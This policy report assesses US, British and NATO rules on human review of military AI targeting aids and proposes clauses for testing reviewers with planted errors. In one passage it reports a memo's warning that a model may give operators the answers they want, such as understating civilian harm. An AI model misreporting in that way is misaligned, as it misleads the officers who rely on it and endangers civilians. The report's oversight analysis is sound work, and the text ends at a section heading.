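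For decision aids, the critics have the better argument. A government can see whether a rival has built a missile, but weak human review is hard to detect even from inside the army doing it. A promise to preserve human judgement therefore means little without evidence that the review works. Making the promise binding would not be enough, since Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is binding and still does not require armies to test reviewers. A voluntary agreement to test staff with planted errors and share the proportion they catch would do more to reduce the risk of weak review than a treaty that required "appropriate training".

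Armies would be reluctant to publish such figures, because an enemy could learn from them which tools to deceive. They might still share the figures with allies, and the Pathways already encourage exchanges of information "where consistent with national security". The endorsers of the Political Declaration have also promised to refine its measures or add new ones, so they could add repeated tests without negotiating a new text. Under paragraph A, states should have their armed forces adopt the declaration's principles. Any endorser's defence ministry could act sooner than the group by writing paragraph G, with a pass mark, into a military order that binds its own staff.

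## United States rules

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, already sets binding rules on human judgement for the whole department, including the armed services and the commands that fight wars. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, and some recent documents use only that name.) But the directive is about weapons, so it protects the judgement of an officer with a ranked target list only if the list counts as part of a weapon.

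### Which version is in force

The Department of Defense issued the public text on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. No new version was publicly known by 2 December.

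The 2023 text therefore appears to still be in force, but this is not certain. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but the public may not hear of it. Anyone relying on the directive should first check the department's official list of issuances.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive mainly requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise these "appropriate levels" of judgement, a phrase that sets no fixed minimum. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The primer explains that the judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

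Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing a missile has less time to deliberate than a planning staff. But the directive doesn't specify an amount of time, so if an armed service decided that 40 seconds per target was appropriate, a critic couldn't use the directive to prove it wrong.

The duties on interfaces and training are more specific. A trained operator must be able to understand the interface easily and see the system's status, for example by seeing clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These duties would help a drone pilot whose screen marks a truck as a rocket launcher, but the certification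 would cover the pilot's training, not how many wrong marks the pilot catches.

Tests must be realistic and include opponents who try to fool the system. The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction", so testers have good reason to watch the operator as well as the machine. After the system is fielded, the detailed testing duties concern changes to the system and its surroundings. When the software changes, testers must check that the system's critical safety features have not degraded. No clause clearly requires anyone to retest operators who get worse at spotting the system's mistakes.

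Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers both times include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, they and the under secretary for acquisition must verify that the system, its interface and its training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to testing person and machine together, although it sets no pass mark. The officials must also verify that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's "use" that could contribute to failures. Such changes could arguably include operators who have stopped checking.

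The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. It also explicitly exempts weapons intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, although the Congressional Research Service's summary could be read as requiring review of them. The officials therefore examine human judgement when a machine will select the target, but not when a person will select it on a machine's advice.

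### Which decision aids count as part of a weapon

Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* states that the directive "does not extend to" tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. The directive's glossary seems to contradict this. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, and the definition includes weapons that identify potential targets, prioritise selected targets or, like many decision aids, point out potential targets to operators.

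However, the definition covers only a "weapon system" with these functions, and the directive expressly excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems". The glossary refers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", so a lawyer arguing that the directive covers a separate target list would have to rely on that entry. The table applies an ordinary reading of the directive to six tools.

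| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software on an armed drone that marks trucks for the drone's pilot | Yes | The software is part of a weapon system. |
| The same software on an unarmed surveillance drone | No | The directive excludes unarmed platforms. |
| A Patriot air defence battery in manual mode | Yes | The battery is a weapon system in either mode. |
| A separate program that ranks targets for a planning staff | Probably not | The program is not itself a weapon system. |
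| A language model that suggests a munition and writes the rationale | Probably not, if separate from the weapon | The model is not itself a weapon system. |
| A program that sends approved targets straight to armed drones | Unclear | It depends on whether the program and the drones form one weapon system. |

The first two rows show that the directive's boundary has little to do with how the software affects the reviewer's judgement. The same software could mislead two analysts in the same way, but the directive would cover only the one whose drone carries a missile.

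The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. An analyst working through a separate target list in an office operates neither, so the duty to certify operators' training would not cover that analyst. If a semi-autonomous missile then carries out the strike, the directive requires the commander who authorises its use to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war. But that duty does not oblige anyone to give the commander a second source of evidence about the target.

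Rosen and Anderson-Samways are therefore right about separate targeting programs, their main concern, but their claim is too broad for software built into a weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande also find the directive too narrow. According to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), they object that the directive classifies weapons by what the munition does, which leaves out software that assigns targets and coordinates attacks across hundreds of platforms. They would treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

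Proponents of the proposed change accept that it would require a new definition, which supports the view that the current one excludes decision-support software. The change would help with software that runs an attack. It would help an officer reviewing a target list only if the new definition also covered software that waits for a person's approval.

### Principles that cover all military AI

The five ethical principles that the defence secretary adopted in February 2020 cover more systems than the directive, which reproduces them. They apply to the department's AI capabilities in general, including decision aids. Staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The only bias the principles mention is unintended bias in the AI. They require testing throughout the life of the AI but do not require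 anyone to test its users.

In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which mainly stress oversight, verification, "real-time monitoring" of the technology and cooperation with allies. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, asked officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects how they followed these tenets. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

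Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Still, if officials do not know whether anyone will monitor the software, they probably have not arranged to monitor its reviewers. Alissa Czyz, who directed the survey, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division, which helps teach the tenets, had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The watchdog reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

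In 2024, the previous administration issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* and a companion framework on governing AI in national security. Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in NSPM-11. He did not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. Any requirements the framework set for people who rely on AI therefore no longer apply, unless an agency has kept them in its own rules.

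NSPM-11 covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct problems. For a decision aid, the outcomes could reasonably include targets that people wrongly approve. Trump also ordered a new policy on governing AI, due by 3 September, and standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum on its "capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security", both due by 3 October. The memorandum does not require tests of human reviewers, but these documents could.

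### Strategy, doctrine and Congress

The Pentagon promises more use of decision aids in its AI strategy for 2026. In a January memo quoted by KJZZ, the department set out to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". It could pursue that aim with strict tests of reviewers or with none, so the strategy's score should be "unknown" until someone has checked the full memo.

In its unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Joint Staff warned against over-reliance on AI. According to NDTV, the doctrine also describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A wrong strike now needs somebody's approval, but with such systems one could go ahead because a tired officer did nothing. The Joint Staff wrote that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine does not include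 any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to oversee standards for realistic tests, and its chief AI officer to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. Without a new directive, either official could require tests of how well operators catch the software's errors. But guidance limited to weapons would not cover targeting software that isn't part of a weapon.

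Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The defence secretary must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of any waiver issued under the directive. A targeting program outside the directive would not trigger this notice, regardless of how many strikes it recommended.

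Section 1533 of the same act may be more useful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention that a Pentagon team on "Artificial Intelligence Model Assessment and Oversight" will develop a standard assessment framework under this section. The team's name suggests it will assess models, but a model could pass even if its users approve most of its mistakes. The framework's score on measurement depends on whether it also assesses the users.

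For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, with authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that only the Senate's bill contains this provision, section 917, and that the final act may omit it. The command could test how crews work with robots, but it would not obviously be responsible for a planning staff that reviews targets for ordinary aircraft. The rest of the act would have to be judged on its final text.

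The Pentagon has a stricter rule for AI output in software development. Its instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the instruction covers national security systems, so it could apply to the code of a targeting program. Directive 3000.09 has no similar clause for the targets the finished program recommends.

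### What the dispute with Anthropic shows

A supplier could in principle use its contract to limit a decision aid that government rules do not cover. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how weak this protection can be, although it is unclear how far the company's limits extended. The title of a Congressional Research Service note, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests that at least some of the limits concerned autonomous weapons, but it does not show whether any also concerned decision aids. The military's use of Anthropic's models in Maven during the Iran war does not settle this, because that use could have complied with the disputed limits or breached them.

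An appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable AI that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. This is a reasonable precaution, because a contract dispute should not deprive soldiers of their maps during a battle. But it also means that a supplier who discovered that reviewers were approving everything could not switch the tool off, and only the government could make the staff stop using it.

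### The Pentagon's case for speed

The strongest reason for quick approvals is that delay can also kill people. In NSPM-11, Trump complains that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI while competitors developed their own with little regard for human oversight. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used similar reasoning in a memo of 28 September on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Under the memo, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review.

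This argument is convincing for a base under drone attack, where a sensor that arrives a year late protects nobody, but less so for a list of buildings that a staff prepares over several weeks. Testing reviewers also need not delay any strike, because a staff can do it in peacetime. Hegseth's memo gives such tests some support, since it counts a delivered system as a success only once people can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training.

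EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Even a memorandum that fully protected Americans' privacy could leave an analyst with too little time to check a target abroad.

### How the rules score

The directive's scores below are for the 2023 text.

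| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Ethical principles, 2020 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly. It covers software that is part of a weapon, but not separate targeting software. | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition | No. It mentions faulty human-machine interaction, but neither automation bias nor deskilling. | No. The only bias they mention is in the AI. | No |
| Duty | Yes. The services must design weapons for human judgement and certify operators' training. | Partly. Staff must use appropriate judgement and care. | Partly. Officials must set up training on AI. |
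| Measurement | Partly. Officials must verify a demonstration before fielding some autonomous weapons, but there is no pass mark. | No. They require tests of the AI only. | No. It orders new test methods, but not tests of users. |
| Upkeep | No. The services must review the training, but need not retest the people. | No | No. Agencies must review their guidance every year, but not their staff's performance. |
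| Consequence | Partly. Officials can refuse to field an autonomous weapon if the demonstration fails. | No | No. Agencies can end a supplier's contract, but weak review has no consequence. |

The directive's scores are too generous for most decision aids. The "partly" scores for measurement and consequence both come from the senior review, and they fall to "no" for software in a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected. None of the scores applies to a staff whose software is outside the directive's scope. The "yes" on duty is also debatable, because the services have so much freedom to decide what is appropriate.

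### What the proposed amendments would change

A memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways proposes extending the directive to decision aids. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. The Pentagon would also keep readable records of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would have to review decision aids as a means or method of warfare. Separately, the memo proposes training operators, commanders and technical staff about the ways these tools fail, including automation bias, cognitive offloading and deskilling.

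The amendments would raise the directive's score on scope to "yes". If the Pentagon also wrote the training proposal into the directive, the score on recognition would become "yes" too, because few texts on military AI mention both automation bias and deskilling. The duties are less promising. Skitka's students made about as many errors when she told them they must verify the program's instructions, and holding pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. An order to review every target "carefully" could fail in the same way, especially if the officer still has fifty targets to approve in a shift.

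Records of the software's reasoning could help, but an officer might trust a fluent rationale too much. The memo warns that a model may produce the answers operators want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. The records would be more useful to an auditor, who could compare them with the original intelligence and find out which errors the officer should have caught.

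The memo also calls for testing decision aids in realistic simulations, including under time pressure. These tests would check whether the AI is reliable and follows its operators' intent. The Pentagon could also test the operators by putting a targeting staff in the same simulations and counting how many of the tool's errors they approve. The memo does not propose such a count, repeated tests of the same staff, or any response to poor results.

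## British, NATO and other national rules

The American directive leaves out most targeting software that is not part of a weapon, but Britain's main rule on military AI covers it. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), binds all the ministry's staff, including those who only use the software. It covers both object-recognition software for surveillance and decision aids that develop courses of action, but not search engines or low-risk office programs.

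### What JSP 936 does for the reviewer

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, while "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as they can. Several clauses that are most useful to a reviewer use "should". For example, when software gives an operator advice, the project team should identify alternative sources of information and where they come from. An analyst looking at a truck would then know that last week's drone footage exists. The ministry includes this clause because it helps to show how much the AI may influence the operator's decisions, and the team should include that influence in its risk analysis.

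Users must take part in developing and testing a system, including after software updates. Teams must also set requirements for how people will work with the system, with criteria for accepting it, but they can choose what the criteria measure. For example, a team could require reviewers to catch 80 per cent of planted errors, or only to be able to read the screen at night.

JSP 936 addresses risks closely related to automation bias, though it doesn't use the term. The ministry warns that believable but wrong output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. The ministry also wants training to help users "calibrate their trust" in a system, which involves avoiding both rejecting good advice and following bad advice.

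JSP 936 also does not cover loss of skill, although some of its clauses could help to prevent it. Training is supposed to include difficult cases that force people back to older ways of working. An analyst who regularly practised this would keep some unaided skill, but JSP 936 does not specify how often to practise. Leaders are also responsible for ensuring that staff "maintain appropriate competencies". A commander could claim to have met this requirement by keeping analysts up to date with the software, even if their ability to work without it faded.

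After fielding the AI, staff must monitor its performance and check that it is still operating in the conditions it was approved for, but they need not monitor the reviewers in the same way. If AI supplements or replaces human decisions, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. That could produce a record of how well people did the job unaided, which an army needs to detect deskilling, but only if somebody measured their work before the AI was introduced.

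### Who accepts the risk

Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, ministers must approve uses rated critical. The command or agency concerned approves those rated minor or moderate.

The rating is based on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For a decision aid, the main safeguard is often the human reviewer. In the earlier example of a tool that makes 100 errors, a team that expects reviewers to catch 80 would rate the risk from the other 20. If reviewers catch only 30, 70 errors get through, but the tool keeps its lower rating and may never reach a senior official. The ministry could avoid this by requiring evidence of how many errors reviewers catch before a team counts human review as a safeguard.

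Staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable limits, but careless review does not make a system do that. They must also halt a system that is causing severe harm. This could include harm from careless review, but somebody would first have to notice the harm.

Seventeen defence organisations have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits a yearly statement of assurance. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's report on these officers, describes the ministry's progress as "at a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The officers make sure the right processes exist, but they do not test or certify systems. An officer could therefore truthfully report that a command reviews every target, yet not know how many errors the reviewers catch.

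The requirements are also less strict than the word "must" suggests. In the cover note, the ministry says JSP 936 is in many ways an "ideal end state", and that teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. Admitting these gaps is more honest than claiming full compliance, but the ministry set no general deadline for compliance.

### "Checks" and "involvement"

Britain has separate rules for AI that supports decisions and for autonomous weapons, and small differences in their wording can matter to a targeting officer. Under JSP 936, when AI supports important or risky decisions, its output "should have additional checks applied" by "a relevant subject matter expert". The Ministry of Defence's policy on autonomous weapons, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026), is that "there must be context-appropriate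 human involvement" when weapons "identify, select and attack targets".

| Point of comparison | JSP 936 | Policy on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No: "should" | Yes: "must" |
| What do people have to do? | "additional checks" | "human involvement" |
| Who has to do it? | "a relevant subject matter expert" | Any human |
| What does it apply to? | The AI's output | "weapons" |

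Suppose software recommends an attack on a truck beside a warehouse. Under the JSP 936 clause, an imagery expert should also examine the truck, so the officer deciding on the strike has good grounds to ask for the expert's findings first. A superior in a hurry could skip this check, but would be departing from what the ministry itself considers good practice. The weapons policy gives the officer no similar grounds, because it does not cover a separate decision aid. Even if it did, approving the strike after five seconds could count as involvement.

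Staff may therefore skip the more useful clause. That clause also has gaps, since the expert may see only the images the software used and may be out of practice.

The phrase "context-appropriate" gives ministers wide discretion. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. According to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), he maintained that this did not contradict existing policy. If he was right, the policy already allows some attacks in which no person chooses the particular target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar limits.

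Another minister, Luke Pollard, has since told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. That would establish who is accountable for a wrong strike, but not how carefully anyone must check the target.

### Unpublished guidance and parliamentary criticism

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. A search found no later version. The ministry also planned a second part containing guidance and best practice, including a framework for assessing ethical risk. A web page titled *JSP 936*, from a project with the ministry's research laboratory, lists Part 2 as a toolkit that the public cannot access. Part 2 may contain a good test for reviewers, but a test that appeared only in guidance would not be compulsory.

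A revision would be timely because Britain is building a much larger decision aid. POST (2026), Parliament's science and technology office, describes the planned Digital Targeting Web as a decision-support system that links sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The first parts were due in 2026. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a radar detects a suspected enemy tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches the tank to the best nearby weapon. The drone is a valuable second source if somebody also uses its pictures to check what the vehicle is.

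One design criterion in the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) is "Assume automation; prove trust". Suppliers are to prove trust through security and transparency, which concern the software and not its users. The criterion also calls for audit trails that nobody can alter. If these recorded how long each officer looked at each target and how many targets they rejected, the ministry would have the evidence that is missing for Gaza and Iran.

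The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to "proceed with caution" and ensure proper democratic oversight. The government replied that caution was already embedded in its approach, Computer Weekly reports. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, published by War on the Rocks in October 2026, distinguished nominal review from informed human control and called for mandatory testing. For decision aids, such testing would help only if it included the people who review the tools' output.

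The same month, an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In a reply recorded in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran pointed to work at the UN, the REAIM summits and NATO. The UN and REAIM texts on military AI are not binding, so NATO is the only one of the three that might have binding rules.

### What NATO's principles commit its members to

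In NATO's first AI strategy, from 2021, the alliance and its members committed to six principles for the AI they develop or consider deploying. NATO (2022) lists them as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The commitment is broad enough to include decision aids. The phrase "bias mitigation" alone does not count as recognising automation bias.

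A principle does little for an analyst until a national ministry or a NATO commander turns it into an order, and each may do so differently. For example, two countries could both say they had followed the principle of reliability, even if one tested only whether the software recognises trucks and the other also tested whether its analysts notice when the software is wrong.

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 as a forum to help members put the principles into practice. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 mentions that the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could give members a common test, but certifying the software alone would not show whether its users catch its errors.

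NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Its priorities include further implementing the principles and making members' AI systems more interoperable (NATO, 2024). At the time, NATO had not released the full document, and its official summary contained few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). It is therefore unclear from the summary whether the full strategy covers human review.

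### One Maven, many national rules

Interoperability creates a problem that national rules do not fully solve. On 25 March 2025 NATO completed its purchase of a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform* reports that the system supports both targeting and planning. The purchase took only six months. In Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, a representative of NATO's military headquarters said that nine member countries were already using Maven.

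Suppose an analyst from one country accepts Maven's identification of a truck as a rocket launcher, an officer from a second country adds the truck to a NATO target list, and a British crew is ordered to attack it. The first country may require analysts to consult a second source, while the second may require only a signature. The British crew sees that two allies have approved the target and may reasonably assume that both checked it.

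JSP 936 partly addresses this. Before Britain uses foreign AI, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. But it is unclear whether a British crew "uses" Maven when it attacks a target from a list that Maven helped to produce. Even after examining the software, the officer might not know how long the first analyst looked at the truck.

JSP 936 requires labels on documents and images that AI helped to produce. A target file from an ally without such a rule may have no label, so a British officer might not realise that the identification came from software and would then have no reason to ask an expert to check it.

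Staff may also disagree about what the shared tool does. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. In a multinational headquarters, one officer might believe that Maven flags old intelligence while another assumes a colleague does.

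NATO could reduce these problems by setting one standard for everyone who uses Maven in its headquarters, whatever their nationality. Members might resist a test that could disqualify their officers, and might prefer to accept each other's certificates. Accepting them is reasonable only if they all measure the same thing.

NATO's exercises are already a good place to test how mixed staffs perform. The Joint Warfare Centre, which directs the largest of them, trained some of its own staff on Maven in August 2025 so that it could include the system in exercises (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). An exercise could show whether officers from several countries catch a planted error or each leave it to the others. This is worth testing early because the system was new to its users. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

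### "No rule" or no published rule?

The lack of a published text does not prove that a country has no rule. The Israeli military, for example, cites directives on examining targets, but outsiders cannot read them to see how much examination they require or what happens to a unit that does too little. The score for those directives is therefore "unknown".

Some of the British rules are hidden too. In the public version of JSP 936, the ministry replaced direct references to its internal policies with the words "extant internal policy". Readers can tell that further rules exist, for instance on reporting ethical concerns, but not what they contain.

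Diplomatic positions are poor evidence of what national rules require. For example, a government's support for a REAIM text does not show what its officers must do with a ranked target list. Scoring France, Germany, the Netherlands, China or Australia would require the orders that bind each country's staff.

A ministry that keeps its test results secret could still publish that it tests reviewers, how often it tests them and what happens to those who fail. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether an army has a demanding test or has never tested anyone.

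### How the published rules score

The scores below are for Part 1 of JSP 936 and for NATO's commitment to its six principles.

| Question | JSP 936, Part 1 | NATO's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes. It lists decision-support tools. | Yes. They apply to AI in general. |
| Recognition | Partly. Users must learn how far to trust a system, but it does not mention loss of skill. | No. They name neither automation bias nor deskilling. |
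| Duty | Yes. Teams must design systems so that people stay in control, and must train staff. | No. Members have made a commitment but decide for themselves how to keep it. |
| Measurement | Partly. Users must take part in testing, but there is no pass mark for catching errors. | No. Reliability is a requirement for the AI, not for its users. |
| Upkeep | Partly. Users must take part in tests after software updates, but need no regular retest. | No |
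| Consequence | Partly. Staff must withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably, but weak review is not itself a reason to do so. | No |

JSP 936 scores higher than the American directive on scope, recognition and upkeep. Its "yes" on duty is generous, because its clauses on alternative sources and expert checks are only recommendations. The directive is stricter in one respect, because it requires senior officials to verify a demonstration of human judgement before certain autonomous weapons are fielded. British teams must already set criteria for accepting a decision aid, so the ministry could require those criteria to include a minimum catch rate without writing an entirely new rule.

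## Requirements that would cover the risk, and how to test them

To cover the risk, a rule needs more than a minimum catch rate. It must also apply to the right software, give reviewers the means to reach that rate and stop a staff that misses it. The clauses below turn each of the six questions into an order that a defence ministry could give its own forces. The figures are examples.

| Question | Model clause |
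|---|---|
| Scope | This order applies to any software whose output can affect whom or what our forces attack, when, or with which weapon, even if a person approves every attack. |
| Recognition | Users may follow wrong advice, miss what the software omits, reject sound advice, or lose the skill to work without it. Tests and training must cover all of these. |
| Duty | Reviewers must record their own judgement before they see the software's advice, and must have evidence that the software did not use. Nobody may review more targets in a shift than their personal limit. |
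| Measurement | Before a staff uses the software in operations, it must catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors and approve at least 90 per cent of sound recommendations while working with it. |
| Upkeep | The staff must repeat the test every six months, with the software and without it, and must practise without it every month. An auditor from outside the command must examine how often reviewers override the software. |
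| Consequence | A staff that fails must stop using the software for targeting until it passes. Only an officer outside its chain of command may grant an exception, in writing and for no more than 30 days. |

### Which software the order covers

The scope clause covers software that affects an attack, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Its drafters must decide how indirect that effect may be. If every effect counts, the order also covers weather forecasts and fuel planning, and testers would soon have no time to check target lists. A ministry could apply all the clauses to software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or estimates civilian harm, and require only good records for the databases that supply it. The order should still cover those databases, because the mistake at Minab began in one.

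Armies could avoid the order by describing a ranked target list as a map display. An auditor could detect this by sampling approved targets and tracing each one back to the program that first suggested it. The clause has failed if the traces repeatedly lead to unregistered programs.

The recognition clause takes almost no effort to adopt and has little effect by itself, but it means the test must include planted omissions. A test without them would show that the testers had ignored the clause.

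### A first judgement and a limited caseload

People rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites. Recording that first judgement also lets an auditor distinguish cases in which the advice changed someone's mind from cases in which the person already agreed with it. When the first judgement matches the advice, though, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

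Nobody can judge a thousand hours of footage before the software searches it, so the ministry has to choose where to require a first judgement. It could require one for every target that somebody proposes to attack. The reviewer would see the images of the truck without the software's label, score or rationale, and record what the truck seems to be and why. The reviewer would still know that the software had picked the truck, unless the army mixed in some trucks that it had not picked. At two minutes per target, a shift with fifty targets would spend 100 minutes on this step. The step fails if reviewers enter "cannot tell" every time and wait for the software's answer, but those entries would be visible in the log.

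Medicine has a precedent for limiting caseloads. People who screen cervical smears search many normal slides for a few abnormal cells. The US rule, quoted by the screeners' society ASCT (2012), allows each person at most 100 slides in 24 hours and forbids laboratories to use that number as a performance target. Laboratories must also set a personal limit based on each screener's performance and reassess it at least every six months. According to the fuller text on omb.report, this limit is based partly on rechecking 10 per cent of the cases the screener called negative. New York State's proposed standards, from the Wadsworth Center (2026), would allow 80 slides in a working day of at least eight hours, or about six minutes each.

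American regulators have adapted the cytology screening limit to software that selects which parts of a slide to examine. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected parts and finds nothing abnormal, and as one and a half if a full manual review follows. An army could use similar weights, allowing reviewers to dismiss a weak recommendation after a short look but requiring a full review before they approve any attack.

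A caseload limit requires more reviewers or fewer targets. It fails if the maximum becomes a quota, and one sign would be reviewers reaching exactly their limit every day. The limit also needs to cover the commander who gives final approval, or that step could still be rushed.

### Planting errors

Many airports already test screeners with planted threats, using software to project stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of real luggage, because real bombs are very rare in passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Screeners at the airport in the study found 88 per cent of the planted threats.

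The same study shows how such a test can go wrong. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and the results suggest that 34 per cent of planted images have a visible flaw or an unlikely scene. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners can therefore learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. An army would have the same problem if its planted launchers had the wrong shadows. It could check for this by including real mistakes that the software has made. If analysts catch the artificial errors but miss the real ones, the test is measuring how well they spot fakes.

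An army could not copy the airports' method directly, because a fictional target on a live list might lead to an attack on a real building. It would have to plant errors in an exercise, or in a copy of the day's work with no connection to weapons. The planted errors should be about as rare as errors in ordinary work. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, so a test in which half the recommendations are wrong would overstate how well staff catch errors.

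Testers must also know the right answers. Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, criticise a compulsory American test in which smear screeners examined ten slides. About one in five of the slides that three experts and a biopsy agreed were mildly abnormal did not get consistent enough answers from practising screeners. The critics represented the professions taking the test, so they had an interest in an easier one, but the inconsistency they describe is a real problem. An army should first try out its planted errors on analysts from another unit. It should drop an error if the evidence doesn't clearly show that it is an error, but not merely because most analysts miss it, since that may be the most useful error in the test.

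Birdsong and colleagues also object that the test examined people individually and without their usual computer aids. A targeting test should therefore use the whole staff, with its usual tools, sources and deadlines. Volunteers are a poor substitute for that staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, and the four without it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

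### How many errors a test needs

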